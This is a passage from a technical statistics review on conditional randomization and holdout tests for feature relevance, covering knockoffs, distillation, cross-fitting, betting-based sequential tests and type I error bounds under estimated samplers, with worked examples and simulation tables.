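However, the hybrid does not cleanly test that explanation, because it exceeded the FDR target for some models, and a method that makes more false selections usually finds more relevant features too. The knockoff rule requires the signs of the irrelevant w_j to behave like independent coin flips, and resampling one feature at a time does not ensure this. The hybrid also lacked the calibration that the HRT used to guard against errors in the conditional distributions.

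It also replaced the knockoffs themselves. A knockoff lasso has to fit 1,000 columns, half of them artificial, and the way the analyst constructs those columns can matter a great deal. Spector and Janson (2020), in *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability*, study the standard construction, which makes each knockoff as weakly correlated with its own feature as possible. If normal features all have the same correlation of 0.5 or more with one another, this construction makes the sum of a feature and its knockoff the same for every feature:

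X_1 + X̃_1 = X_2 + X̃_2, so X_1 − X_2 = X̃_2 − X̃_1.

If the outcome depends on X_1 − X_2, a lasso can predict it equally well from the two knockoffs, with coefficients of the same size, so the fit gives no basis for choosing the real features. Spector and Janson prove that power can fall to zero as the data grow, for any importance measure that treats all features alike. The theorem assumes that positive and negative coefficients are equally likely and that the number of rows grows more slowly than the square of the number of features. Their alternative knockoffs make it hard to reconstruct a feature from the other columns. In one simulation with a correlation of only 0.4, these knockoffs more than doubled the power of a ridge regression.

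The HRT benchmark has a correlation of exactly 0.5. Tansey and colleagues generated the knockoffs with a standard software package but do not say which construction they chose, so the 15% may be partly due to the construction.

Shaer and Romano found a smaller gap on different data, with 100 features, 30 of them relevant, and a correlation of 0.6 between neighbors. With 600 rows, the cross-validated HRT found 24% of the relevant features and knockoffs found 13%. With 1,400 rows, they found 70% and 59%. The dCRT was within two percentage points of the HRT throughout.

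### Why random forests did worse

Random forests were the clear exception to the benchmark's pattern, with low power in every trial. A decision tree sorts rows by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether X_7 is above 0.3, and makes the same prediction for all rows with the same answers. Tansey and colleagues suggest that the low power comes from ties, which occur when the artificial values fall on the same side of every split as the real ones.

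Ties are probably only part of the explanation. The changes produce a tie only if they leave the total loss over the holdout rows the same, which will mostly happen when the forest barely uses the feature. But a forest can lose power without any ties. Suppose the feature has a linear effect and a tree splits on it once, at its conditional mean. If every row reaches that split, the test keeps about 80% of the signal it would have with a correct linear model, so a coarse prediction does little harm by itself. If the split lies deep in the tree and only 5% of rows reach it, the other 95% contribute nothing to the test, and the signal drops to 0.80 × √0.05, or about 18% of its full value.

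Tansey and colleagues propose using more trees, trained on different random samples of rows, so that the splits fall in many different places. They also suggest combining the HRT with the conditional permutation test. Shaer and Romano used 100 trees instead of 20, and their forest still had the lowest power of all their models. It found 4% of the relevant features where the lasso found 16%, and 21% where the lasso found 71%. Their forest also predicted poorly, so its low power may have had causes other than the splits.

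### Does better prediction mean more power?

In the benchmark, accuracy and power are correlated across models. For any one feature, the correlation can be very weak, because a model's accuracy may come entirely from other features.

In this example, the feature has β = 0.2 and v = 1, the noise has variance 1, and the remaining features contribute a variance of 3 to the outcome. With 200 holdout rows and a 5% level, the linear formulas give the following results.

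| Model | r² | Power for the tested feature |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect on the other features, ignores the tested one | 0.74 | 0 |
| Uses only the tested feature | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Correct for all features | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The first and third models are almost equally accurate, but only the third can detect the feature.

Accuracy and power are more closely linked when an analyst tests many features and the signal is spread among them. In the benchmark of Tansey and colleagues, a model could predict well only by using many of the 40 relevant features, and the smaller errors of such a model also made each feature easier to detect. The pattern within each type of model is harder to interpret because each fit used a different dataset, and a dataset with a clearer signal by chance would raise both r² and power.

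Shaer and Romano report both prediction error and power for the cubed outcome. They used 100 features, of which 30 were relevant, with 400 training rows, 400 holdout rows and an FDR target of 20%. The table shows averages over 100 runs with the weakest signal. The prediction error is the root mean squared error. The outcome has a variance of 1, so always predicting its average would give an error of about 1.

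| Model | Prediction error | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.967 | 0.199 |
| Lasso | 0.973 | 0.155 |
| Kernel ridge | 0.988 | 0.204 |
| Random forest | 0.993 | 0.044 |
| Neural network | 1.018 | 0.142 |

Kernel ridge regression predicted worse than the lasso but found more relevant features. The neural network did worse than a constant prediction but found three times as many relevant features as the forest. This may be because the network responded to the right features but too strongly, which harms predictions much more than it harms the test. All five models kept the FDR below the target.

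With a stronger signal, the ranking by power followed the ranking by accuracy much more closely. With enough data, the HRT can find every relevant feature. In the simulation by Giesecke and colleagues with 500,000 holdout rows, it found all 12 in all ten runs, including two that affected the outcome only through their product.

### Training a model for power

Since accuracy is an imperfect guide to power, Shaer and Romano train the model for both. Let L be the model's loss on the training rows and L_j its loss when artificial values replace feature j. Their method, called maximum risk discrepancy (MRD), minimizes

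(1 − λ)·(ordinary training objective) + λ·(average over features of σ(L − L_j)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The second part becomes smaller as L_j rises above L, so it rewards a model whose predictions get worse with artificial values. λ sets the balance between the two parts.

Each training step picks a random subset of the features, draws new artificial values for them, and adjusts the model to lower the combined objective. Shaer and Romano set λ in proportion to the ordinary model's validation error, up to a maximum of 0.8, so power gets more weight when the outcome is hard to predict.

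The gains were largest where power was low. These are the results for the cubed outcome:

| Model | Weakest signal, ordinary | Weakest signal, MRD | Strongest signal, ordinary | Strongest signal, MRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.155 | 0.243 | 0.885 | 0.898 |
| Elastic net | 0.199 | 0.269 | 0.893 | 0.900 |
| Neural network | 0.142 | 0.156 | 0.741 | 0.768 |

For the lasso, the relative gain fell from 57% with the weakest signal to 1.5% with the strongest. In a separate simulation that varied the number of rows, MRD nearly doubled the lasso's power at 1,000 rows, from 0.097 to 0.189, but at 4,000 rows power rose only from 0.921 to 0.927. The largest absolute gain in these two simulations was 11.5 percentage points, or between three and four of the 30 relevant features. It came at 1,500 rows, where MRD raised the lasso's power from 0.288 to 0.403.

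Much of the lasso's gain probably comes from avoiding zero coefficients, which leave the test with no power to detect a feature. Shaer and Romano found several cases in which the ordinary lasso set a relevant feature's coefficient to zero and the MRD lasso did not, and no cases of the reverse. The neural network, which has no such coefficients, gained much less.

In a simulation with a linear outcome and a weak signal, ordinary ridge regression, which sets no coefficients to zero, had a power of 0.467, compared with 0.377 for the lasso and 0.457 for the MRD lasso. Switching from the lasso to ridge regression therefore raised power at least as much as training the lasso for power did. The MRD elastic net had the highest power of the four, 0.502. The MRD lasso had more power than the ordinary lasso despite its larger prediction error, 1.021 against 0.998.

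MRD requires the features' conditional distributions during training as well as testing, and it doesn't apply to a model someone else has built. Too large a λ can also reduce power when the ordinary model already finds most of the relevant features.

### One pretrained model for both tasks

Salem used TabPFN, the pretrained network for tables, both to predict the outcome and to draw the artificial values. The statistic was the average log density that the model predicted for the observed outcomes. Katsevich and Ramdas proved that this kind of statistic is best when the model is correct. Salem held out 20% of the rows, tested at the 5% level and repeated each experiment five times. The outcomes below are written without the noise.

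| Problem | Outcome | Relevant features | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear | 3X_1 − 2X_2 + X_3 | 3 of 10 | 1.00 |
| Dense linear | X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4 + X_5 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Weak signal | 0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2 | 2 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Noise block | X_1 + X_2 | 2 of 20 | 1.00 |
| Correlated linear | X_1, with X_2 similar to X_1 | 1 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Friedman 1 | 10·sin(πX_1X_2) + 20(X_3 − 0.5)² + 10X_4 + 5X_5 | 5 of 10 | 1.00 |
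| Friedman 2 | X_1² + X_2X_3 − X_4 + sin(X_5) | 5 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Friedman 3 | arctan((X_1 + X_2)/(X_3 + 0.1)) + X_4² | 4 of 10 | 0.40 |
| XOR | 1 if exactly one of X_1 and X_2 is positive | 2 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Threshold | 1 if X_1 > 0.5 | 1 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Conditional null | sin(X_1), with X_2 similar to X_1 | 1 of 2 | 0.00 |

TabPFN found every relevant feature in eight of the 11 problems, including XOR, which is another form of the two-coin problem. A linear model would have no power on XOR.

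Salem links the three weaker results to nonlinear relationships and interactions between features. But XOR and Friedman 1 also contain interactions, and a weak signal explains the Friedman 2 result at least as well. In Friedman 1, every relevant feature contributes at least twice as much variance as the noise. If the features in Friedman 2 are also uniform between 0 and 1, X_2 and X_3 each contribute only about 3% as much variance as the noise. By the linear formula, 80% power then requires about 70 to 100 holdout rows for X_1, X_4 and X_5, but about 220 for X_2 and X_3. Finding X_1, X_4 and X_5 but missing X_2 and X_3 would give exactly the reported 0.60.

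The results for the two problems with similar features are hard to reconcile. Salem gives the same formula for both, X_2 = X_1 + 0.1·noise, and states a correlation of about 0.7 for the linear problem. With standard normal noise, that formula gives a correlation of 0.995, and a correlation of 0.7 would need about ten times as much noise.

The difference affects power. At a correlation of 0.995, the linear problem needs about 630 holdout rows for 80% power, while at 0.7 it needs about 20. The signal in the sine problem is about three quarters as strong, so the two problems should give broadly similar results if they share a formula and a sample size. But the test found X_1 every time in the linear problem and never in the sine problem. The paper's text doesn't make clear which correlation each experiment used, or give the number of rows. If the correlation in the sine problem was 0.995, a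 power of zero is weak evidence about TabPFN, since any model would need many rows to separate two features that closely correlated.

Five repetitions also leave wide margins of error. The estimated power of zero comes from only five tests of one feature, and a test with a true power of 45% would miss the feature all five times in about 5% of cases. The highest type I error rate, 10% on the correlated linear problem, is two rejections in 20 tests. If the tests were independent, a valid test at the 5% level would produce at least two rejections in about 26% of sets of 20. Salem ran no other model on these problems, so the study doesn't show whether TabPFN has more power than a lasso or an ordinary neural network.

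## Tests that avoid giving up data

The HRT uses each row either to train the model or to test the feature, so neither step uses the full dataset.

Testing on fewer rows can lower power even without any error in the fitted model. In *The leave-one-covariate-out conditional randomization test*, Katsevich and Ramdas (2020) simulated data with 200 rows and 1,000 features, 50 of them relevant, and trained the HRT on half of the rows. They also ran an HRT that used the true relationship instead of a fitted model, and it sometimes had less power than a CRT on all 200 rows. By the linear formula, testing on 100 rows instead of 200 multiplies the signal by 0.71, which would lower a power of 0.87 to 0.62.

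The split also makes the result partly random, because a different division of the same data gives a different p-value.

### Cross-validation

The cross-validated HRT of Tansey and colleagues tests every row with a model that did not see it:

1. Divide the rows into M folds of equal size, such as five.
2. For each fold, fit a model to the other M − 1 folds.
3. Score each fold with the model that did not train on it, and average the losses to get t.
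4. For each of K resamples, draw new values of X_j for all rows and score each fold with the same model as before.
5. Compute the p-value as in the ordinary HRT.

In their benchmark, a neural network with five folds had higher and less variable power than with a single 80/20 split.

The HRT's proof of validity does not cover this version, because the models that score the columns were trained on data from the real column but not from the resampled ones.

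An example with two rows shows that this can matter, and therefore that no proof of validity can cover every model. Suppose the outcome is yes or no, a fair coin sets an irrelevant feature, and each row is its own fold. The model predicts the training row's outcome if the two rows have the same feature value, and the opposite outcome otherwise. On the real data, the two predictions are either both right or both wrong, each with probability ½. On a resample, each prediction is right with probability ½ independently of the other, so both are right with probability ¼. The p-value is therefore about ¼ in half of all datasets, twice as often as a valid test allows.

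More ordinary models can behave much better. Take the earlier regression of pure noise on a single irrelevant feature, where scoring the model on its own training rows doubled the error rate to 10%. With two folds A and B, let S_A and S_B be the sums of feature times outcome in each fold, scaled to have variance 1. The slope from each fold is proportional to its sum, so in large samples the test compares

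real column: S_A·S_B + S_B·S_A = 2·S_A·S_B

resampled column: S_A·S̃_B + S_B·S̃_A.

Given S_A and S_B, the resampled quantity is normal with mean 0 and variance S_A² + S_B². The p-value is the area under the standard normal curve beyond 2·S_A·S_B/√(S_A² + S_B²). This ratio also has a standard normal distribution, so the p-value is uniform and the error rate is exactly 5%. With five folds, the same calculation gives an error rate of about 4%.

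That agrees with Tansey and colleagues, who found valid or conservative p-values in their simulations but left a proof for later work. For a different conditional test, *MATCH* (2026) proves that cross-fitting is valid in large samples under certain conditions, and that it has strictly more power against weak effects than a single split.

### Combining p-values from separate folds

An analyst who wants a guarantee of validity can compute a separate p-value for each fold. Each p-value is valid because the model used for it was fitted without that fold's data. The analyst must then combine p-values that depend on one another in an unknown way. Giesecke and colleagues note that suitable combinations of these p-values are also valid, but that it is unclear whether pooling the scores across folds is valid.

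One such combination is twice the median p-value. If it is at or below α, at least half of the p-values are at or below α/2. Under the null, the expected share of p-values that small is at most α/2, so the probability that at least half are that small is at most α. Another combination is the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest of the M p-values by M.

Both methods reduce power. The table applies the linear formula to 200 rows with β = 0.2, v = 1 and unit noise. It assumes every fold's model is correct and treats the folds as independent.

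| Method | Power at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| One fold of 40 rows | 0.34 |
| Twice the median of five p-values | 0.09 |
| Five times the smallest of five p-values | 0.53 |
| Cross-validated HRT on all 200 rows | 0.87 |

The median does worse than a single fold because it requires three weak tests to succeed together. *Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity* (2024) examines tests of whether a treatment affects some people more than others, and similarly finds that the median does not recover the power of the full sample. In the same setting, treating the fold results as independent produced too many false rejections.

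That paper's solution is to order the folds and train each model only on earlier ones. Each p-value is then valid whatever happened in the earlier folds, so the analyst can combine them as if they were independent. In the example above, the first fold would be used only for training and the other four would supply 160 test rows, for a power of about 0.80. The actual power would be lower, because the first models are trained on very few rows.

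### Distillation

The distilled CRT (dCRT) keeps all the rows and leaves a column out instead. Liu and colleagues describe its basic version as follows:

1. Regress Y on the remaining features, using all n rows and any method. Keep the residuals r, the part of the outcome that the remaining features do not predict.
2. Subtract from X_j its conditional mean given the remaining features. Call the difference d.
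3. Compute T = |sum of r·d| / (sum of d²), the size of the slope when r is regressed on d.
4. For each resample, recompute d and T but keep the same r.
5. Compute the p-value as in the original CRT.

The p-value is valid because the regression in step 1 never uses the tested column, real or artificial.

In the five-patient trial, the dCRT gives the same one-sided p-value as the HRT but uses only these five patients, while the HRT needed others to train its model. A least-squares regression of the outcome on severity alone gives the line 0.63 + 1.51z, with residuals 1.06, −0.33, −0.16, −0.74 and 0.17. The conditional mean of treatment is ½, so d is ½ for treated patients and −½ for the others. The sum of r·d is 1.07. Of the 32 possible treatment columns, only the one that differs from the observed column in row 3 alone gives a higher sum, 1.23, so the one-sided p-value is 2/32. With the two-sided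 statistic in step 3, the mirror images of those two columns also count, so the p-value is 4/32.

If X_j is normal given the remaining features, with variance v, no resampling is necessary. With r fixed, the sum of r·d over artificial values is normal with mean 0 and variance v·(sum of r²). Replacing the denominator of T with a constant barely changes the test, and the p-value becomes

p = 2·(1 − Φ(|sum of r·d| / √(v·sum of r²))).

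Suppose 200 rows each have v = 1, the r² values sum to 208, and the r·d values sum to 40. The statistic is then 40/√208 = 2.77, so p is about 0.006. This p-value can fall below 1/(K + 1), which helps when the cutoff is strict.

For other continuous features, the analyst can first transform d to a normal distribution. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, this caused essentially no loss of power for a skewed feature. For a binary feature, the transformation has to add random noise, and power was up to about 40 percentage points lower than with resampling.

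Katsevich and Ramdas derive a similar formula for the HRT when the feature is normal and enters the model linearly with coefficient b. Let e again be the model's error with X_j at its conditional mean. A resample's total loss is then the sum of (e − b·Ũ)², where Ũ is normal with variance v. Dividing this total by b²v gives a noncentral chi-square variable, whose tail areas standard software can compute.

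The dCRT can save computing time by skipping the features that a lasso ignores. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, this had no perceptible effect on its power.

### How much power distillation saves

Liu and colleagues compared the dCRT with a single-split HRT on up to 1,400 rows and 3,200 features, with several kinds of outcome and correlation. The dCRT consistently had higher power, by up to about 50 percentage points. Katsevich and Ramdas, who developed the same idea in parallel, also found a large advantage for the dCRT. Their comparison used 1,000 rows and 500 features, with 20% of the rows held out for the HRT and a Bonferroni correction for both methods.

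In simulations by Shaer and Romano, the gap to the cross-validated HRT was at most two points, so most of the 50-point gap probably comes from splitting the data rather than from any advantage of residuals over losses. The dCRT's advantage over cross-validation is its guarantee.

Regressing Y on the other features first removes only the part of the tested feature's contribution that the other features can also explain, and no valid test can use that part. Liu and colleagues found essentially no difference in power between the dCRT and the original CRT once they corrected for two properties of the lasso coefficient. The lasso sets some coefficients to zero, which can only hurt the original test, and it can shift the coefficient's null distribution away from zero.

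### Interactions that distillation misses

Reducing the remaining features to a single prediction discards information about how they interact with X_j. Liu and colleagues give an example with three independent standard normal features Z_1, Z_2 and Z_3:

X = Z_1 + noise, Y = Z_2 + X·Z_3 + noise.

The best prediction of Y from the Z's is Z_2 + Z_1·Z_3, which leaves the residual r = d·Z_3 + noise. The effect of d on r is positive in rows where Z_3 is positive and negative in the others, and it averages to zero. If all the noise has variance 1, the basic dCRT at the 5% level rejects in about 17% of datasets, and adding rows does not raise that rate. An HRT whose model learns the product X·Z_3 would have power approaching 1.

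A second version of the dCRT keeps the k remaining features with the largest lasso coefficients, where k is about 2·log(m). It regresses r on d and on the product of d with each of these features, then adds the squared slope for d to the average of the other squared slopes. Its power was up to about 25 percentage points higher than that of the basic version in simulations with interactions, and slightly lower in simulations without them.

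This version looks for interactions only with features that have a strong effect of their own. In the example, Z_3 has no linear effect on Y, so the lasso would probably not select it from among hundreds of features. In one highly nonlinear simulation, replacing the lasso with a random forest raised power by as much as 50 percentage points.

### Comparing two artificial copies

*Semi-knockoffs* tests any fitted model on the rows that trained it. To avoid the bias that this would normally cause, it never scores the real column and compares the losses on two artificial copies instead:

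1. Regress X_j on the remaining features. For each row, the first copy is the predicted value plus a residual from a randomly chosen row.
2. Regress X_j on the remaining features and Y. Build the second copy in the same way from this regression.
3. Run the model on both copies and record the two losses for each row.
4. Compare the losses with a paired test such as the Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones have higher ranks overall.

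If the null is true, Y does not help predict X_j, so the two copies have the same distribution. If the feature is relevant, the second copy contains information about Y, and a good model predicts Y better with it than with the first.

In the linear case with normal variables, the second copy has the same relationship to Y as the real feature. The expected gap in loss is therefore 2bβv, as in the HRT, but now on all n rows. The comparison is noisier because it is between two random copies, rather than between one real column and many resamples as in the HRT. This doubles the variance, which reduces the signal about as much as holding out half of the rows would. Training on every row still improves the model, and repeating the random draws recovers some of the lost signal.

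The main simulations had 300 rows and 50 features, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighboring features, and 50 repetitions. In one, the outcome was linear in the first quarter of the features and the model was gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. The HRT was noticeably less powerful than the methods that do not split the data. Avoiding the split helped most clearly in smaller samples. Using five random permutations of the residuals instead of one also clearly increased power.

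In another simulation, the outcome was a single feature plus noise, and a second, irrelevant feature was a noisy copy of the first. The dCRT had low power, while Semi-knockoffs with five permutations had the highest. *Semi-knockoffs* attributes the dCRT's low power to distillation, because regressing on the noisy copy removes most of the relevant feature's signal.

That explanation does not fit the linear formula. Given its noisy copy, the relevant feature has a conditional variance of just under 0.2. Its coefficient is 1, and the noise variance is 0.25. With 300 rows, a dCRT using the feature's true distribution would have a signal of about 11 and would almost never miss the feature. The failure more likely comes from the experiment's estimate of that distribution or its implementation of the test.

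### What the theory of Semi-knockoffs covers

*Semi-knockoffs* proves that the p-values are valid for any model and sample size if the analyst knows two conditional expectations exactly: X_j given the remaining features, and X_j given the remaining features and Y. For continuous features, the method does not need the rest of the conditional distribution. Under the same condition, a version that uses the knockoff selection rule controls the FDR.

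In practice, both regressions are estimates. For regularized regressions, which penalize large coefficients, the paper proves that including an irrelevant Y changes the coefficients by order 1/√n. The distributions of the two losses then differ by a similar amount. The test's validity with estimated regressions remains a conjecture. The argument for it is that a good model barely responds to an irrelevant feature, so estimation errors should rarely change which copy has the lower loss on a given row.

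The regression on pure noise shows how strict "rarely" has to be. Suppose the analyst uses ordinary least squares for the model and for both regressions, all on the same n rows. The model's slope and the coefficient of Y in the second regression have the same sign, because both are computed from the sum of feature times outcome. The second copy is therefore shifted slightly in the direction that lowers the model's loss. This shift changes which copy has the lower loss in only about one row in √n, but the Wilcoxon test combines evidence from all n rows. At the 5% level, it rejects this true null in about 14% of large datasets.

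A penalty that shrinks the coefficient of Y reduces the excess, and the simulations in *Semi-knockoffs* did not show such inflation. But the proven rate of 1/√n is too slow to guarantee validity.

### Betting on one row at a time

A sequential test extends the ordering of folds to single rows, using each new row first to test the current model and then to help train the next one. *Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting* (Shaer, Maman and Romano, 2022) describes the test as a game in which the analyst starts with one unit of toy money and bets against the null.

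The basic quantity is an e-value, a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null is true. A large e-value is evidence against the null. Under the null, its chance of reaching 1/α is at most α, since otherwise its average would exceed 1.

Suppose the model fitted to earlier patients in the trial is f = z + 2x, and patient 1 arrives with z = 1, x = 1 and y = 3.2. The analyst stakes half of the current wealth on the real treatment giving a lower loss than an artificial one. A coin flip gives the artificial value x = 0. The real loss is 0.04 and the artificial loss is 4.84, so the analyst wins and the wealth grows from 1 to 1.5. If the coin had given x = 1, the losses would have tied and the wealth would have stayed at 1. For patient 5, an artificial value of 0 would lower the loss from 1.44 to 0.64 and halve the wealth.

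If treatment has no effect, the real and artificial values are interchangeable given z and y. A win and a loss are then equally likely, and the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. The average is 1 for any model and any stake, as long as the analyst chooses them before seeing the new row. The wealth after any number of bets is therefore an e-value.

Ville's inequality gives the stronger guarantee that, under the null, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The analyst can therefore check the wealth after every row and reject at the 5% level as soon as it reaches 20. Checking an ordinary p-value this way would produce too many false rejections. In one simulated example, the wealth for a relevant feature reached 20 after about 300 rows, while the wealth for an irrelevant feature stayed close to 1.

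Averaging the multiplier over several artificial values makes it depend less on which values happen to be drawn. For patient 1, the two possible coin flips give 1.5 and 1, which average to 1.25. Shaer and colleagues use this kind of averaging to increase power.

### Betting with a likelihood

Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X*, choose the bet that makes the logarithm of the wealth grow fastest on average. If the outcome truly has density p(y | x, z), the best multiplier is

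p(y | x, z) / (average of p(y | x̃, z) over artificial values x̃).

This is the sequential counterpart of the likelihood statistic that is best for a CRT. For patient 1, with normal noise of variance 1, the density is proportional to 0.98 for the real treatment and 0.09 for the other. The multiplier is 0.98 divided by the average of the two, 0.535, which gives 1.83. The multipliers for the other four patients are 1.60, 1.46, 1.54 and 0.80, so the final wealth, the product of all five, is 5.3.

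An e-value of 5.3 corresponds to a p-value of 1/5.3, or 0.19, compared with 0.0625 for the HRT on the same rows with the same model. The e-value result is weaker because the test must remain valid whenever the analyst stops.

When the average comes from M random draws, it must also include the real value, for the same reason that the CRT p-value has an added 1. Each multiplier is then at most M + 1, but their product has no limit, so a betting test can reach a very strict cutoff with few artificial values per row.

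### How many rows a betting test needs

In the linear example with β = 0.2, v = 1 and unit noise, an HRT with a correct model needs about 160 holdout rows for 80% power at the 5% level. A betting test with the same model needs about 220 rows available to reach that power, but it often stops early and uses about 125 on average. An HRT that trains on half of its data would need about 320 rows in total.

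Grünwald and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with a yes-or-no outcome and a logistic regression that they updated after every row. They compared the betting test with a CRT that refits the regression on each resample and so uses all the rows. To reach a given power, the betting test required a higher maximum number of rows, but on average it used no more rows than the CRT and sometimes fewer. When the feature had no effect, the betting test rejected in 4.4% of 800 runs at the 5% level, even though it could stop at any point up to 2,000 rows.

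The regression had only a few coefficients, so its predictions quickly became useful. With hundreds of features, the early bets would rely on poor models and earn little. Grünwald and colleagues leave that case to further research.

Stopping early saves data only if rows are still being collected. For a finished dataset, the relevant figure is the 220 rows, and the result also depends on the order of the rows. The analyst can repeat the game in several random orders and average the final wealths, because an average of e-values is an e-value even when they depend on one another.

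### Choosing the bet

The likelihood bet is optimal only if the analyst knows the density of the outcome, and most machine learning models supply a prediction instead. Reyero-Lobo and colleagues compare two ways of betting with such a model. The first treats exp(−η·loss) as if it were the density, where η is a number to choose. The second, called coin-betting, multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ·(loss with the artificial value − loss with the real value),

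where the losses have an upper limit and the stake λ is small enough to keep the wealth from going negative.

D denotes the difference in parentheses, and its mean is the gap Δ. For small stakes, log wealth grows by approximately λΔ − λ²·E[D²]/2 per row on average. This growth rate is highest at λ = Δ/E[D²], where it equals Δ²/(2·E[D²]). Halving the gap while E[D²] stays the same therefore quadruples the number of rows needed.

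Reyero-Lobo and colleagues show that neither bet is always better when the signal is weak. Coin-betting uses only the fact that the two losses are interchangeable under the null, so it ignores some of what the analyst knows. But it has only λ to estimate, while the exponential bet also loses growth whenever exp(−η·loss) describes the real density poorly. On HIV drug-resistance data, most of the bets based on interchangeable losses detected a small effect that the exponential bet missed.

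They also derive the best possible bet that uses only the two losses. If q(a, b) is the joint density of the real loss a and the artificial loss b under the alternative, the multiplier is

2·q(a, b) / (q(a, b) + q(b, a)).

The analyst can estimate q from the losses on earlier rows, which is much easier than estimating the density of the outcome given all the features. A mixture of valid bets is also valid, so a test could start with coin-betting and shift toward density-based bets as rows accumulate. The best way to do this is still an open question.

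## When the feature's distribution has to be estimated

The proof that the p-values are valid assumes that the artificial values are drawn from the feature's true conditional distribution. An experimenter who assigns treatments by coin flip knows that distribution. Most other analysts have to estimate it, so their p-values are only approximately valid.

### Why the tests need an assumption

A test cannot avoid the problem by making no assumptions. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) prove the theorem mentioned at the start: for continuous distributions, a test that is valid for every distribution satisfying the null has no more power than one that rejects at random. This holds at any sample size, even if all the variables lie within fixed limits.

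A test that often rejects when X_j is relevant cannot be valid for every distribution that satisfies the null. Suppose X_j is relevant in the original data. We round one of the remaining features to ten decimal places, then write the value of X_j into the later decimal places, in a scrambled code that looks like random digits. Without the code, nobody can tell the new dataset from the old one. But the remaining features now determine X_j, so the null is true. A test that often rejects on the original data must therefore also reject too often under some of these codes.

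This trick requires a continuous remaining feature. If the only remaining feature takes two values, the analyst can instead split the rows by its value and run an ordinary permutation test in each group.

The model-X assumption rules out the hidden codes, because an analyst who knows the distribution of X_j given X_-j knows whether the remaining features determine X_j. Shah and Peters note that conditional independence is testable when this distribution is known. In practice, the tests rely on a weaker assumption, which Tansey and colleagues state for the HRT, that the analyst can approximate the feature's conditional distribution reasonably well.

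### How far the type I error can rise

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. Berrett and colleagues prove that if the null is true and the resamples come from an estimated distribution, then

P(p ≤ α) ≤ α + (total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of the whole column).

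To see why, suppose the real column were replaced with one more draw from the estimated distribution. All K + 1 columns would have the same distribution, and the test would reject with probability at most α. The replacement changes the probability of any event, including a rejection, by at most the total variation distance. The argument requires an estimate that does not depend on the tested column or the outcomes in the test rows. The analyst can meet this condition by estimating the distribution from the training rows or from additional rows without outcomes.

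The earlier example with two features shows how the bound behaves. X_1 and X_2 have a correlation of 0.9, the outcome is X_1 plus noise, and X_2 is irrelevant. The true mean of X_2 given X_1 is 0.9·X_1. Suppose the sampler, meaning the estimated distribution that supplies the artificial values, uses 0.8·X_1 instead, with the correct variance of 0.19. For a normal feature with the correct variance, the distance is

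2Φ(√n'·d/2) − 1,

where d is the root mean squared error of the estimated mean, divided by √v. Here d is 0.1/√0.19, or about 0.23. The distance is about 0.39 with 20 holdout rows, 0.89 with 200, and above 0.999 with 1,000. A single row gives little evidence of whether a column is real or artificial, but the evidence accumulates over many rows.

A larger holdout set therefore requires a more accurate sampler. If the sampler is a linear regression with k coefficients fitted to N separate rows, d² is about k/N, so the bound depends on n'·k/N. Berrett and colleagues conclude that N must be much larger than n'·k. With 200 holdout rows and 499 remaining features, guaranteeing an excess of at most 5 percentage points would require fitting the sampler to more than 6 million rows. With the usual 80/20 split, N is four times n', so collecting more data does not lower the bound, which is about 57 percentage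 points even with ten coefficients. Adding many rows without outcomes can lower it, since they increase N but not n'.

Zhong, Kuffner and Lahiri (2021), in *Conditional Randomization Rank Test*, prove the same bound for a more general test, whose statistic can use the real column and all the resamples together. They also derive a second bound that is partly multiplicative. For each resample, they take the log of the ratio between the probability of the real and artificial columns as they are and their probability with the roles swapped. The error rate is at most about e^ε times the intended level, plus the probability that any of these logs exceeds ε. Added terms matter more with strict cutoffs. An excess of 0.01 is small next to a 5% level, but it is 50 times the cutoff of 0.0002 in the earlier example with 500 features.

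### Why the bound is pessimistic

Berrett and colleagues also prove that, with many resamples, the excess can come arbitrarily close to the total variation distance, but only with the statistic that best detects errors in the sampler and the least favorable α. In the two-feature example, the sum of X_1·X_2 over the rows is such a statistic, although it ignores the outcome. With 200 rows, a one-sided 5% test using this sum rejects in about 94% of datasets, almost exactly what the bound allows.

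That statistic is useful for checking the sampler, though not for testing whether X_2 is relevant to the outcome. Because it ignores the outcome, its p-values are valid whenever the sampler is correct, so a very small p-value is evidence that the sampler is wrong.

Ordinary statistics can be much less sensitive. Berrett and colleagues simulated 50 test rows with 20 remaining features and used the correlation between the tested feature and the outcome as the statistic. They estimated the sampler's coefficients from separate rows without outcomes. With more than 50 of these separate rows, the type I error was very close to 5%, although even with 500, the total variation bound would allow it to exceed 5% by about 50 percentage points.

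### When errors in the model and the sampler multiply

For the HRT, the damage from a bad sampler depends on the outcome model. Suppose again that the model predicts bX_j + g(X_-j), and that X_j is irrelevant. Let δ be the sampler's error in the mean of X_j on a given row, and let a be the model's error there, apart from noise, when X_j takes its true conditional mean. If the sampler has the correct variance, the expected rise in squared loss is

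Δ = b²·E[δ²] − 2b·E[a·δ].

Both terms contain b and δ. The gap is therefore zero if the model ignores the irrelevant feature or if the sampler is correct.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, which they call double robustness. Under mild conditions on the loss, the average rise in loss for an irrelevant feature converges to zero if either the sampler converges to the true conditional distribution or the model stops responding to the feature. In a linear model with normal features, and with the model and sampler fitted to separate data, the expected rise shrinks in proportion to 1/N², where N is the number of training rows. The bias of LOCO, which refits the model without the feature, shrinks only in proportion to 1/N.

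This result concerns importance scores. It does not directly carry over to p-values, because a p-value compares the gap with the random variation in the loss, and that variation is also proportional to b when b is small. In those units, the shift is approximately

√n'·(b·E[δ²]/2 − E[a·δ]) / (s√v).

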